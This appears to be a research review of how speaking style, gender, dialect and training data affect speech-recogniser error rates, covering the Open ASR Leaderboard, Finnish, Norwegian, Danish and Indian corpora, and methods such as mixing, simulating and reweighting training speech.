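Recording equipment can affect error rates even when speaking style stays the same. In the donated Finnish speech, WER was 24.6% for recordings made on phones and 27.3% for those made on computers, even though the corpus has fewer phone recordings. Moisio and colleagues guess that phones have better microphones. This 2.7-point difference is small compared with the 50-point gap for parliament-trained recognisers, but it comes from a recogniser trained on donated speech from both kinds of device.

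When Moisio and colleagues listened to the donated recordings with the most recognition errors, they often found extreme background noise. They kept these recordings so that developers could train recognisers to handle such noise. Rescoring the parliament-trained recognisers on only the quiet recordings would show how much noise contributes to the errors, but nobody has done this.

People speak alone in both the Finnish corpus and NB Tale, so overlapping speech explains none of the gap in either. Parliament-trained recognisers would probably do worse in real conversations, where people interrupt each other, than they did in these tests.

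Dialect affects accuracy more in some languages than in others. Among the donated Finnish recordings, the two largest dialect groups had WERs of 25.1% and 26.0%, close to the overall average of 26.1%, while non-native speakers had 31.0%. That recogniser was trained on donated speech, so a parliament-trained one might show larger differences. In *Regional Variation in the Performance of ASR Models on Croatian and Serbian*, Samardžić, Rupnik and Ljubešić found that the better recognisers were not very sensitive to regional variation. Dialect clearly does affect accuracy in Norwegian, but people use dialect more when they talk than when they read, so the effects of dialect and speaking style are hard to separate.

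Spelling rules affect error counts in Norwegian as well as Finnish. Bokmål allows alternative forms of many words, such as "vet" and "veit" for "know". A recogniser that prints one form when the transcript has the other is marked wrong, though a reader would hardly notice the difference. Scripted speech leaves less room for such mismatches, because the word forms are already written in the script.

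The best available test would have the same people, using the same microphones, discuss a subject freely and then read aloud a corrected transcript of what they had said. The words and voices would match, so only the delivery would differ. NB Tale comes close, but its read sentences have a different vocabulary from its spontaneous speech.

### Style and gender compared

Error rates usually differ much more between speaking styles than between women and men. For the audiobook-trained wav2vec 2.0 model in the *ASR4REAL* table, the median WER on ALLSSTAR was 7.9% for women and 8.0% for men. On English read by speakers of five Indian languages, it was 17.2% for women and 21.6% for men. The difference between ALLSSTAR and the Buckeye conversations was 26.6 points. Riviere and colleagues found no strong gender bias in the conversations either, but they do not give separate figures for women and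 men there.

In the donated Finnish speech, a recogniser trained on 100 hours of the corpus had a WER of 24.1% for women and 31.8% for men. Women supplied most of the training speech, so demographic skew could explain this 7.7-point gap. But women also had lower error rates in the Finnish parliament, where they supplied a minority of the training speech, so their larger share of the donated speech may not be the main reason. The gender gap in the donated speech is unusually large, but it is still less than a sixth of the 50-point difference between parliament and donated speech.

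The gap between speaking styles is not quite comparable with the gap between women and men. Tests usually use the same kind of recording for women and men, but recordings of different styles often also differ in microphone, vocabulary and spelling rules. Removing those differences would shrink the style gap, though the Finnish results for read speech and news suggest that it would remain large.

In the French broadcasts that Garnerin and colleagues tested, the recogniser's error rate was higher for women than for men on spontaneous speech but not on prepared speech, so a test of prepared speech alone would have missed the gender gap.

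## Large general-purpose recognisers and the tests used to rank them

The recognisers behind captions, dictation and meeting notes are usually trained on far larger and more varied collections of audio than parliamentary debates or audiobooks alone. They handle informal speech much better than the Finnish recognisers trained on parliamentary speech, which got more than half the words wrong. But training on more audio has not closed the gap in accuracy between speaking styles. In March 2026, nine well-known recognisers had error rates about six to eight times as high on English meetings as on audiobooks.

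It is harder to tell whether scale has also closed the gaps between groups of speakers, because the best-known public ranking does not compare women with men, or children with adults.

### What developers disclose about training data

OpenAI has not published Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio or a breakdown of its sources. Asonitis and colleagues class the data as spontaneous speech and give a total of 117,000 hours, a figure that appears to cover only transcribed speech in languages other than English. They also note that OpenAI used version 2 of Whisper to transcribe audio for training version 3, so the transcripts used to train version 3 probably contained some of version 2's mistakes.

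Cohere, an AI company, trained its Transcribe model on 500,000 hours of transcribed audio plus some synthetic data. Cohere (2026) mentions a public audiobook corpus as one source but calls its method of balancing the mix proprietary. The share of parliamentary, broadcast or read speech is therefore unknown for Transcribe, as it is for Whisper.

According to a July 2026 roundup on gmagazine, IBM trained Granite Speech 4.1 on 174,000 hours, and Nvidia repeated recordings from AMI, a corpus of meetings, until they made up about 15% of Canary-Qwen's training data. This information is second-hand, but the AMI detail matters for the scores below because AMI is also the main test of conversation.

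Large technology companies also have speech from their own customers. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, infer from privacy notices and research papers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft train partly on voice commands and dictation. Customers are more varied than members of parliament, but they don't represent the whole public, because older and poorer people are less likely to own the devices. People giving commands or dictating are also talking to a machine, so these recordings would add little conversation.

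### Scores on audiobooks, parliament and meetings

The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face with several partners, ranks recognisers by their average word error rate (WER) on public test sets. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 86 recognisers and 12 test sets. The table uses scores that Cohere (2026) copied from the leaderboard on 26 March 2026. The last column gives the WER on AMI meetings divided by the WER on the easier LibriSpeech test.

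| Recogniser | Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, easier) | European Parliament (VoxPopuli) | Meetings (AMI) | Meetings ÷ audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 1.25% | 5.87% | 8.15% | 6.5 |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 1.63% | 5.37% | 10.03% | 6.2 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 1.42% | 5.84% | 8.44% | 5.9 |
| Nvidia Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 1.61% | 5.66% | 10.19% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1.63% | 6.35% | 10.56% | 6.5 |
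| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 1.54% | 6.80% | 11.86% | 7.7 |
| Kyutai STT 2.6B | 1.70% | 6.79% | 12.17% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI Whisper large v3 | 2.01% | 9.54% | 15.95% | 7.9 |
| Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime | 2.08% | 8.34% | 17.07% | 8.2 |

All nine recognisers did best on audiobooks and worst on meetings, with parliamentary speech in between. The ratio of meeting errors to audiobook errors depends heavily on which audiobook test is used, and falls to between 2.8 and 4.2 with the harder LibriSpeech test. A recogniser can also improve its ratio by doing worse on audiobooks. Cohere's recogniser has a higher ratio than IBM's, although it made fewer errors on meetings.

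Seven of the other eight recognisers have a lower WER than Whisper on meetings (AMI), and for each of them the percentage reduction is larger there than on audiobooks. The comparison between meetings and parliamentary speech is mixed. Cohere Transcribe's WER is 49% lower than Whisper's on meetings and 38% lower on parliament, but Zoom Scribe's is 37% lower on meetings and 44% lower on parliament. In *ASR4REAL*, the audiobook-trained wav2vec 2.0 had a WER about 16 times as high on conversation as on audiobooks. The relative penalty for conversation has therefore probably shrunk since then, although that study used a different corpus of conversations.

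Some of the improvement on AMI may not carry over to other meetings. AMI has public training recordings, and a recogniser trained on them will be adapted to the corpus's microphones, subjects and transcription habits. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that a developer trained on the test recordings themselves.

### How much of the gap is an effect of scoring?

The leaderboard's scoring program removes filler words such as "um" from both the transcript and the recogniser's output before counting errors. This is reasonable, since some recognisers leave fillers out on purpose, but it makes the scores a poor guide for anyone who needs a word-for-word record. It also means missing fillers cannot explain why meetings have more errors.

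Faulty reference transcripts are a more serious problem, particularly for parliamentary speech. FriendliAI's *Qwen3 ASR 1.7B hf orze* gives scores for what appears to be a modified version of Qwen3-ASR, using corrected versions of some test sets. Its WER was 2.73% on VoxPopuli and 7.98% on AMI, respectively 57% and 24% lower than the standard Qwen3-ASR's in the table. The modified recogniser is probably better in general, because its WER was also 19% and 27% lower on the two LibriSpeech tests, which were not corrected. But the much larger drop on VoxPopuli suggests that faulty transcripts caused a good part of the measured error on parliamentary speech.

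If so, current recognisers handle parliamentary speech better than the table suggests, and the gap between parliament and meetings is wider. On the corrected tests, the WER for meetings is 2.9 times that for parliament, compared with 1.7 times for the standard Qwen3-ASR on the uncorrected tests. The developer ran these tests itself, and only on its own model.

Slips of the tongue, such as saying "username" for "password", explain little of the difficulty with meetings. Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025), in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, ran a version of Whisper on 5,300 slips from unscripted podcasts. When a speaker mispronounced a word, the recogniser printed the intended word 81% of the time and the mispronounced form 2% of the time. When a speaker used the wrong word, it printed the intended word 43% of the time and the spoken one 31% of the time. In the remaining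 17% and 26% of cases, it printed neither. The software that sorted the results was about 85% accurate, so these percentages are approximate.

People say about 150 words a minute and make one or two slips. Even if every slip produced one error, the WER would rise by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the gap between audiobooks and meetings in the table is 7 to 15 points. Most of the gap must come from other features of meetings, such as overlapping voices, shortened pronunciations and background noise.

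### Where conversation is not always harder

Results for African languages are less uniform. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) compares recognisers on an earlier set of mostly read speech and a new set of conversational speech. The table gives average WERs for 14 languages.

| Recogniser | Mostly read | Conversational | Conversational ÷ read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara-v2 | 20.6% | 23.8% | 1.2 |
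| Meta Omnilingual, 7B | 27.2% | 32.2% | 1.2 |
| Meta Omnilingual, 1B | 33.1% | 33.9% | 1.0 |
| Google Gemini 3 Flash | 36.8% | 32.1% | 0.9 |
| Meta Omnilingual, 300M | 42.5% | 39.2% | 0.9 |

Two of the five did better on conversation. The averages also combine very different results across languages. The largest Omnilingual model had a lower word error rate on conversation than on the mostly read set in Kinyarwanda (10.4% against 22.2%), but a higher one in Yoruba (36.1% against 23.2%).

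Awobade and colleagues suggest that some recognisers had trained on the conversational recordings or on similar ones. This would fit the results for Akan, where a recogniser trained on picture descriptions did badly on the Bible. Awobade and colleagues may also have lowered the conversational error rates when they prepared the recordings. For two of the three sources, they used their best recogniser to find recordings with unusually high WERs, listened to them, and removed those with bad audio or the wrong transcript. About 90% of the recordings remained. They work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2, the recogniser with the lowest average WERs.

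These ratios are also low because the error rates on read speech are so high. A recogniser that gets a third of the words wrong in read speech has not learned the language well, so a change in speaking style multiplies its error rate by less. The English results have the opposite problem, since an error rate near 1% on read speech makes any other test look many times harder.

### What goes into an average

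The leaderboard's main English ranking weights eight test sets equally. Two consist of audiobooks, one of European Parliament speeches and one of TED talks. Three mix prepared or read speech with spontaneous speech, drawing on company earnings calls, other financial meetings, and a collection of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. The eighth, AMI, is the only one made up entirely of spontaneous speech.

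Meetings still influence the ranking more than you would expect from their one-eighth weight, because recognisers differ widely on them. The averages of Cohere Transcribe and Voxtral Mini are 2.3 points apart, and the AMI meeting test accounts for about half of that gap. On LibriSpeech's easier test, all nine recognisers are within one point of each other.

Leaving out one test set can change an average by more than the difference between leading recognisers. Edge0's *ARK-ASR-3B* reports a state-of-the-art average of 5.04%, but over only seven test sets, without the TED talks. Cohere Transcribe's average rises from 5.42% over eight sets to 5.84% over the same seven, a change slightly larger than the gap between first and sixth place in the table.

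For other languages, the leaderboard has no test of informal speech. Its German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese scores come from three collections of people reading aloud. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 leads with an average WER of 2.67%, but this is almost no guide to how well it would transcribe a staff meeting at a German company.

A separate English ranking uses longer recordings, including earnings calls, TED talks and interviews. Scribe v2 comes first with an error rate of 7.32%, and Cohere Transcribe is fifth with 9.73%, although it did better than Scribe v2 on AMI. Srivastav and colleagues point out that recognisers split long recordings in different ways, so the ranking reflects these differences as well as how well each one handles spontaneous speech.

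In May 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard added 11 private test sets from two data companies, with about 10 hours of read speech and 19 hours of conversation. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that developers can tune their models to public test sets, which raises their scores without making the models more useful. The gmagazine roundup mentions one recent recogniser, MOSS-Transcribe-preview, whose developers disclosed that they had fine-tuned it on the leaderboard's training data.

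The site now shows separate averages for scripted and conversational speech, and for American and other accents. But the default ranking excludes the private sets, partly because the two companies also sell training data, and a recogniser trained on their recordings could have an advantage. According to gmagazine, including the private sets moved Zoom Scribe from fourth place to first. Conversational speech alone cannot explain that change, since six of the 11 sets are scripted.

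Parliamentary speech carries even more weight in the index described in Artificial Analysis' *cohere-transcribe*, which takes a quarter of its score from VoxPopuli, a quarter from earnings calls and half from a set called AA-AgentTalk. If that name means speech addressed to automated agents, the index contains little ordinary conversation between people. Any recogniser trained on VoxPopuli's public training data also has an advantage on the VoxPopuli part of the score.

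### Errors by group since 2020

The best-known study of unequal accuracy, by Koenecke and colleagues (2020), tested now-outdated recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. As Markl and McNulty recount, error rates were much higher for Black speakers of African American English than for white Californians, and the gap was largest for Apple's recogniser. Error rates were also higher for men than for women, especially among Black speakers, and the men tended to use more non-standard forms.

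Koenecke and colleagues attributed the racial gap to differences in pronunciation. A later study found that Google's recogniser also handled some African American English grammar badly, such as "I be in my office", which means that the speaker is usually there. Both studies pointed to a shortage of African American English in the training data.

Markl and McNulty point out that a single WER for all speakers in the 2020 study would have been higher than usual, and readers might have blamed the conversational style of the interviews. Comparing speakers by race showed that style was not the whole explanation, because the white speakers were interviewed too.

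The leaderboard's ranking for long recordings includes 159 hours from CORAAL, the corpus that supplied Koenecke and colleagues' Black speakers, but it lacks the matching interviews with white speakers that they included for comparison. A poor score on CORAAL could come from dialect, speaking style or old recordings, so the ranking cannot show whether the racial gap has narrowed. The gap has probably not disappeared, since *Connecting the Dots* reported in 2026 that recognisers still do worse on minority varieties of English.

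Gender gaps in accuracy now look small on average, at least in formal speech. They averaged well under one point in Attanasio and colleagues' tests on European Parliament recordings, and most models in *AHELM* showed no significant gap on read sentences. But such tests would miss a gap that appears only in spontaneous speech, like the one in the French broadcasts.

Results from Fair-Speech, the corpus of smart-speaker commands, depend on how researchers match the groups and on which recogniser they test. Qwen3 performed best on the age group that Whisper recognised worst, so an audit of one recogniser cannot replace an audit of another.

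Scale has helped children without bringing them level, since Whisper still made more errors on Dutch children than on teenagers.

The leaderboard's new private sets could support a better audit. Women and men are almost equally represented in the three conversational sets from Appen, one of the companies, which also supplied scripted sets with a similar balance. Hugging Face could publish separate error rates for women and men in each style without revealing the recordings. The results would be rough, because Appen's sets contain under five hours of conversation, but they would address the combination of gender and style, which most audits leave out. DataoceanAI's conversational sets are larger but have no published gender figures.

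### The gains reported for EuroSpeech and WorldSpeech

EuroSpeech and WorldSpeech both report that fine-tuning Whisper on their data reduced WER, by an average of 41.8% and 63.5% respectively. Both papers also warn about conversational speech, but their tests could not show whether those warnings were right.

Pfisterer and colleagues tested six languages on FLEURS, a collection of Wikipedia sentences read aloud. They call this an out-of-domain test, which is correct in that the sentences do not come from parliament, but both the readings and parliamentary speech are formal.

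For each language, Pfisterer and colleagues trained on only a few hundred hours of EuroSpeech, choosing those whose official transcripts most closely matched a recogniser's output. These passages were the least edited by transcribers and the easiest to recognise, so they probably contain more prepared speech than the rest of the corpus. The reported gain therefore measures how much training on this part of EuroSpeech improves recognition of speech read aloud.

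Maltese also raises the average reduction. Its error rate fell from 72.2% to 25.9%, a 64% reduction, and without Maltese the average is 37%. The researchers chose the six languages on which Whisper did worst, so the gains would probably be smaller for languages such as French or German.

For WorldSpeech, Asonitis and colleagues tested six languages on FLEURS and another five, which had no suitable public test, on recordings held back from their own corpus. The mean reduction was 59% on FLEURS and 69% on the held-back recordings. The second figure is less convincing because those recordings share the training data's sources, style and editing. If some speakers appear in both the training and test parts, the recogniser would also benefit from familiar voices.

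A large relative reduction in WER can still leave a transcript unusable. Whisper's WER for Lao fell by 69%, from 247% to 76%. In Armenian, the WER fell from 42.7% to 17.8%, but the character error rate (CER) only fell from 9.2% to 9.0%. The recogniser seems to have made about as many character errors as before, but in fewer words. Changes in spelling, spacing or punctuation could produce that pattern, so its recognition of Armenian speech may have improved less than its WER did.

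None of these figures can be used to predict accuracy in conversation. Fine-tuning Whisper on EuroSpeech nearly halved its WER on read Estonian sentences, but that result doesn't show whether its WER on Estonian phone calls fell or rose. A hypothetical WER of 40% on phone calls might have dropped to 30% because the recogniser had learned more Estonian words, or risen to 45% because it had learned to expect complete, formal sentences.

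FLEURS was a practical choice because it covers 102 languages, many of which have no public test of conversation. That reason is weaker now for some languages in WorldSpeech. Asonitis and colleagues reported a 40% reduction for Swahili on FLEURS, and *AfriVox-v2* has conversational Swahili. Running Whisper on the conversational recordings before and after fine-tuning would test the warning directly in at least one language.

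### Consequences outside the tests

A high error rate does not by itself show that anyone was harmed. Markl and McNulty warn that errors could disadvantage speakers of stigmatised varieties when they use phones, apply for jobs or seek health care, but they describe no case in which a recognition error lost someone a job or led to the wrong treatment. Audits do not always look for such cases. HireVue, which screens job applicants using recorded interviews, passed an independent audit that had not studied bias against accents.

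To build a speech corpus, Asonitis and colleagues first used Meta's MMS recogniser to match Burmese recordings to their transcripts. This yielded only a third as many hours of matched speech as a fine-tuned recogniser later did.

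## What repairs the gap: adding, mixing and adapting data

If a recogniser makes far fewer errors after training on a little informal speech, a lack of such speech probably caused many of them. In Finnish and Danish, adding roughly 100 to 160 hours of transcribed informal speech greatly reduced errors. Mixing several formal sources also helps, but researchers have measured the benefit mainly on formal speech. There is little direct evidence that giving some groups of speakers more weight in training, or replacing edited transcripts with word-for-word ones, helps.

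### Formal audio as a base

Moisio and colleagues started from a large network trained on 100,000 hours of untranscribed European Parliament audio, including 4,400 hours in Finnish. They fine-tuned it on 100 hours of speech donated by the Finnish public. Its word error rate (WER) on other donated speech was 24.0% without a separate language model. An older type of recogniser, with separate acoustic and language models, had a WER of 32.6% when trained on the same 100 hours and needed 1,600 transcribed hours to reach 24.0%.

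Formal audio can therefore be useful for pre-training if the network is then fine-tuned on transcribed informal speech. Pre-training uses no text, so the network learns spelling and wording, such as whether to print "mä" or "minä", only from the fine-tuning transcripts. By contrast, the recogniser trained on over 3,000 hours of parliamentary speech with its official text got more than half the words wrong on donated speech.

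The comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because the two recognisers differ in type and the pre-trained network is almost 19 times as large (317 million adjustable weights versus 17 million). Moisio and colleagues also fine-tuned the large network on 37 hours of older colloquial recordings, but it had little advantage over the older type of recogniser. Both had WERs of about 27% to 30% when scored against transcripts from the three companies the researchers hired. The older type used a language model trained on some 76 million words, which may have made up for its lack of pre-training.

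The European Parliament audio is also less formal than a transcribed parliamentary corpus, because Wang and colleagues included committee meetings and live interpretation as well as plenary speeches. The collection has 14,200 hours of untranscribed Finnish but only 27 hours of transcribed Finnish speeches, so most of the Finnish voices probably belong to interpreters, who compose their sentences as they speak. Since the untranscribed audio needs no matching text, hesitant or reworded passages aren't filtered out for failing to match a transcript. Nobody has compared this mix with an equal amount of purely formal or purely informal audio as a base for recognising conversation.

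Untranscribed informal speech also helps, but less than transcribed speech. Moisio and colleagues used a recogniser trained on 100 hours to transcribe about 1,587 further hours of donated speech, then trained a new one on all the data. The WER fell from 30.5% to 28.2%, compared with 23.8% when a similar number of hours had human transcripts.

These methods address stylistic skew but not demographic skew, and the donated speech is itself demographically skewed, since most of it comes from women. Moisio and colleagues did not test for losses on formal speech, but the later Finnish recogniser fine-tuned on both parliamentary and donated speech was also accurate in parliament. This suggests that a recogniser can learn informal Finnish without losing much accuracy on formal Finnish.

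### Mixing read and parliamentary speech

De la Rosa, Braaten and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Norwegian Automatic Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned pre-trained networks on about 100 hours of parliamentary debates, on 411 hours of people reading aloud, or on both. They trained two mixed versions, which differed in how they wrote hesitations and in whether they translated Nynorsk transcripts into Bokmål. The table gives WERs for the smaller of their two networks, used with a language model.

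| Training speech | Parliament (Bokmål) | Read speech (NST) | Read Wikipedia sentences (FLEURS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 7.1% | 19.2% | 13.0% |
| Read speech | 17.3% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| Both, two versions | 6.9%; 8.0% | 4.4%; 4.4% | 9.9%; 9.9% |

Both mixed versions beat both single sources on FLEURS, the out-of-domain test. Adding parliamentary speech to read speech helped even though the FLEURS sentences are also read aloud, so the benefit did not come only from matching the style of the test. A larger network improved by about the same amount.

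De la Rosa and colleagues report that mixing raised the smaller network's WER in parliament from 7.1% to 8.0%. This is weak evidence that read speech does harm, because their other mixed version had a slightly lower WER than the parliament-only network. Without a language model, the same mixed version that had done worse also had a lower WER than the parliament-only network, at 8.3% against 9.8%. Mixing lowered the larger network's WER in parliament from 6.4% to 5.8%.

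The loss was much clearer for Nynorsk. The larger mixed network had a WER of 25.4% on Nynorsk transcripts, compared with 11.5% for one trained only on parliamentary speech with Nynorsk text, some of it machine-translated. The read corpus is all in Bokmål, so many of these errors may be Bokmål spellings of correctly recognised words, though a Nynorsk writer would still have to correct them.

None of these tests shows how mixing affects accuracy in conversation. The mixed sets were also larger than either source alone, so the tests don't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of more data. Mixing Norwegian radio and parliamentary speech without adding hours improved accuracy on spontaneous speech only slightly. Mixing formal sources adds voices, microphones and vocabulary, and may reduce demographic skew if the new speakers are different enough, but it does little about stylistic skew.

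### Conversations assembled from single speakers

Real conversations are expensive to transcribe, so developers also simulate them. In *Mind the Gap*, Polok, Medennikov and colleagues (2026) describe a program that builds conversations from recordings of people speaking alone.

1. It cuts the recordings into pieces at the speakers' pauses.
2. After each piece, it chooses at random what happens next. The same person continues after a pause, someone else starts after a gap, someone else interrupts, or someone else says a few words over the speaker.
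3. It draws the length of the pause, gap or overlap at random, from distributions that researchers can fit to real conversations.
4. It adds the sounds together, with background noise and room echo if wanted.

Because the program places each piece, it can record the transcript, speakers and timings without further labelling. But the pieces are unrelated, and a line from one novel may interrupt a line from another. To keep the recogniser from learning these incoherent sequences, Polok and colleagues left the part of the network that produces text unchanged during training.

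They adapted a version of Whisper to simulated conversations and tested it on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. The error rate in the table is a form of WER that also requires each word to be assigned to the right speaker at about the right time. The test supplied the recogniser with correct information about who was speaking when, so its error rate would be higher in ordinary use.

| Training speech | NOTSOFAR-1 meetings | AMI meetings |
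|---|---|---|
| Simulated from audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 30.3% | 30.7% |
| Simulated from European Parliament speeches | 34.1% | 35.1% |
| Simulated from conversations (otoSpeech) | 28.4% | 36.9% |
| Simulated from AMI close microphones | 25.5% | 18.3% |
| Simulated from NOTSOFAR-1 close microphones | 22.1% | 25.1% |
| Simulated from all five | 20.6% | 16.5% |
| Real meetings | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| Real meetings and all five | 16.3% | 15.2% |

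Combining sources worked better than using any one of them. However, the combined set had 2,500 hours, compared with 500 for each single source, and it included speech from the same two meeting corpora as the tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show that enough audiobooks and parliamentary speeches can replace recordings of meetings.

Parliamentary speech was the worst single source on NOTSOFAR-1 and the second worst on AMI. Polok and colleagues suggest accents, errors in the word timings and a mismatch in style as reasons. Style cannot be the only reason, since speech from real conversations gave even worse results on AMI.

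The researchers also varied the turn-taking while keeping the source speech the same. The error rate on NOTSOFAR-1 was 24.8% when all four kinds of transition were equally likely and 22.8% when their frequencies came from telephone calls. In those calls, interruptions made up 44% of transitions and brief remarks over the speaker made up 20%. Doubling these two frequencies and then rescaling all four to total 100% gave 54% and 24%, and lowered the error rate to 22.1%.

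Changing the turn-taking thus changed the error rate by 2.7 points, while changing the source speech changed it by as much as 12. The lack of overlap in formal corpora seems to explain part of why models trained on them do poorly on meetings, but the speech itself, along with the microphones and rooms, probably explains more. Simulation corrects only the part of the stylistic skew that comes from turn-taking, since it cannot make prepared speech spontaneous.

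Polok and colleagues point out that training on simulated speech alone gave a lower average error rate than training on real meetings, 10.0% against 10.9%. The difference comes entirely from tests made by mixing audiobook readers together, and training on real meetings did better on all three tests with real recordings. Adding simulated speech to real meetings helped preserve accuracy on formal speech, lowering the error rate on single audiobook readers from 2.8% to 1.9%.

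### Danish: recording reading and conversation together

The most direct evidence on adding conversation to formal training data comes from CoRal, an Alexandra Institute project that recorded Danes reading aloud and talking. The institute's *Røst-v3-whisper-1.5b* lists character error rates (CERs) for several recognisers on both kinds of speech.

| Recogniser | Fine-tuned on | Conversation | Reading |
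|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large v3 | Nothing further | 27.5% | 10.1% |
| Røst v1, from Whisper | Reading | 35.6% | 4.0% |
| Røst v3, from Whisper | Reading and conversation | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Hviske v2 | Reading | 29.4% | 4.0% |
| Hviske v3 | Reading and conversation | 15.1% | 4.5% |
| Røst v1, from wav2vec 2.0 | Reading | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Røst v2, from wav2vec 2.0 | Reading and conversation | 24.2% | 6.4% |
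| Røst v3, from wav2vec 2.0 | Reading and conversation | 13.7% | 5.9% |

Fine-tuning Whisper only on read-aloud speech more than halved its errors on that kind of speech but made it worse at conversation. The WorldSpeech paper warns of this kind of harm, although the formal speech here was read aloud, not parliamentary. A developer who tested only on read-aloud speech would have thought the recogniser had improved greatly.

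Adding conversation to the training data cut the CER on conversation by two-thirds compared with Røst v1, but raised it by half a percentage point on read speech. The gap between the two styles shrank from 31.6 percentage points to 7.1. Most of the original gap therefore came from training, not from any unavoidable difficulty of conversation. The speakers in the conversation test also read aloud for the other test, so different voices are unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

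The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Alvenir's *roest v1 whisper 1.5b* describes that version as Whisper trained on the first release of CoRal for 30,000 steps. Version 3 was trained for the same number of steps but on a later release, so the read-aloud material may have changed too. The conversation test has only 24 speakers and comes from the same project as the training data, so it probably overstates the accuracy of recognisers trained on that data.

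The smaller wav2vec 2.0 models are a partial exception, since version 2 did worse on conversation than version 1 even though its training data included some. Version 3 did much better than both. The Alexandra Institute lists the starting point for *Røst-v3-wav2vec2-315m* as XLS-R, a network pre-trained on many kinds of audio, including parliamentary proceedings and audiobooks. As in Finnish, a model pre-trained this way did well on informal speech once its transcribed training data included such speech.

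### What it costs to recruit speakers

Alexandra Institute's *Speech technology* announced a grant of 14 million Danish kroner for CoRal and a target of 1,000 to 1,500 hours. In an information sheet, the institute asked volunteers for two and a half hours each, including an hour of reading and an hour of conversation, and said it expected more than 2,000 people to take part. The finished corpus has just over 710 hours from just over 1,000 people aged 11 to 97, and about 167 of those hours are conversation.

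Alexandra Instituttet's *Danish Conversational and Read-aloud Speech Dataset* (2026), the slides from the project's closing webinar, describes some of the difficulty of collecting new speech data. Each recorded hour took two to three hours of work to collect, not counting coordination, and eight to ten hours to transcribe. About 20% of the material was lost because it was of poor quality or contained personal information. Young people and speakers with foreign accents were especially hard to recruit.

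The data reflect those difficulties. According to the CoRal project, women supplied 72% of the read training material and 70% of the conversational material. People aged 50 or over supplied 58% of the read material and 63% of the conversational, while those under 25 supplied only 6% and 8%. CoRal covers every Danish dialect area and corrects much of the stylistic skew of parliamentary speech, but it overrepresents older women, where parliamentary recordings overrepresent middle-aged men. The conversation test had no speakers of the East Jutland dialect, although they supplied a quarter of the conversational training material.

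Javed, Nawale and colleagues (2024) set firmer quotas for *IndicVoices*, a corpus of 22 Indian languages. They aimed to balance women and men and to draw at least 15% of speakers from each of four adult age groups and each of four levels of education. People who could speak a language but not read it skipped the reading tasks. The first release had 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people, of which 9% was read aloud, 74% was one person speaking freely and 17% was conversation. Nobody under 18 took part, so developers who need children's speech must still add it from elsewhere.

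Pairs of strangers mostly exchanged small talk about where they lived and what they did. The team therefore gave them roles, such as a customer and a shopkeeper haggling over vegetables, and connected them by telephone. These conversations are improvised, but more formal than a call between relatives.

The work involved 1,893 people, including about 700 transcribers. Participants received half a day's local wages. Quotas also gave people a reason to cheat. Javed and colleagues found that some people gave false ages or genders or posed as several participants, so they began checking identities by video.

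A recogniser trained only on IndicVoices had a WER of 15.0% on Hindi, compared with 34.0% for Whisper and 20.5% for Google's USM. But the test recordings also came from IndicVoices, and the results combine all three styles, so they don't show how much the recogniser gained on conversation or whether it lost accuracy on formal speech from elsewhere.

*VAANI* collects speech more cheaply by having people describe pictures. It has 31,255 hours of spontaneous speech in 105 languages, but only 2,043 of those hours are transcribed. Most of the rest is useful for pre-training, but in Finnish, pre-training worked well only when combined with transcribed informal speech. The dataset also contains no dialogue.

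In the webinar slides, some companies ask for more everyday conversations between people who know each other, even in CoRal, and one calls its sound quality unrealistically good.

### Giving some groups more weight

Developers can also rebalance the training data without making new recordings. To even out the genders in CoRal's read training data, they could sample each man's recordings about 2.7 times as often as each woman's (72.0 ÷ 26.3). This makes errors on men's speech count for more in training but adds no new male speakers. Since extra hours from a single reader did not reduce errors on unfamiliar accents, repeating a few voices is unlikely to substitute for recruiting more speakers.

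Published attempts to correct demographic skew have had discouraging results. Giving extra weight to the worst-recognised examples led to more errors on accented conversations than ordinary fine-tuning did, and evening out a moderate gender imbalance had small and inconsistent effects. Neither result shows how the method affects accuracy on parliamentary or broadcast speech.

Repeating recordings by style might be more useful. Nvidia reportedly repeated meeting recordings, but there is no published comparison with a version trained without the repetition. Repetition might also help with small dialect collections. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) describes adding professionally recorded dialects to a training set whose other sources are far larger. The dialect recordings may have little influence unless they are given extra weight.

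Resampling is better established as a way to build a fair test. For each district, Javed and colleagues drew many random groups containing 20% of the speakers, then looked for one with a varied mix close to their target. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(g) × ln(p(g) / q(g)),

where p(g) is group g's share of the sample and q(g) is its target share. If the target is half women and half men, a sample with 70% women has D = 0.082 and one with 55% has D = 0.005. An exact match gives zero. This makes error rates more representative but does nothing to lower them.

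### Transcribing what people actually said

Word-for-word transcripts address the part of stylistic skew that comes from editing. Solberg and Ortiz's Norwegian parliamentary corpus keeps dialect words as members said them, stores a standard equivalent beside each one and marks words that speakers broke off. Fine-tuning on it reduced errors on spontaneous speech, but the researchers did not train a second recogniser on the official text of the same meetings. The improvement may therefore come from the more spontaneous speech in the recordings rather than the word-for-word transcripts. No published experiment seems to have made that comparison.

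IndicVoices also has two versions of its transcripts. One follows the pronunciation, so Hindi "mujhe" (to me) is written "muje" if the speaker said it that way, and the other uses standard spelling. A developer can train a recogniser for captions on the standard spelling and a recogniser for linguists on the version that follows pronunciation, and could run the missing experiment by comparing the two.

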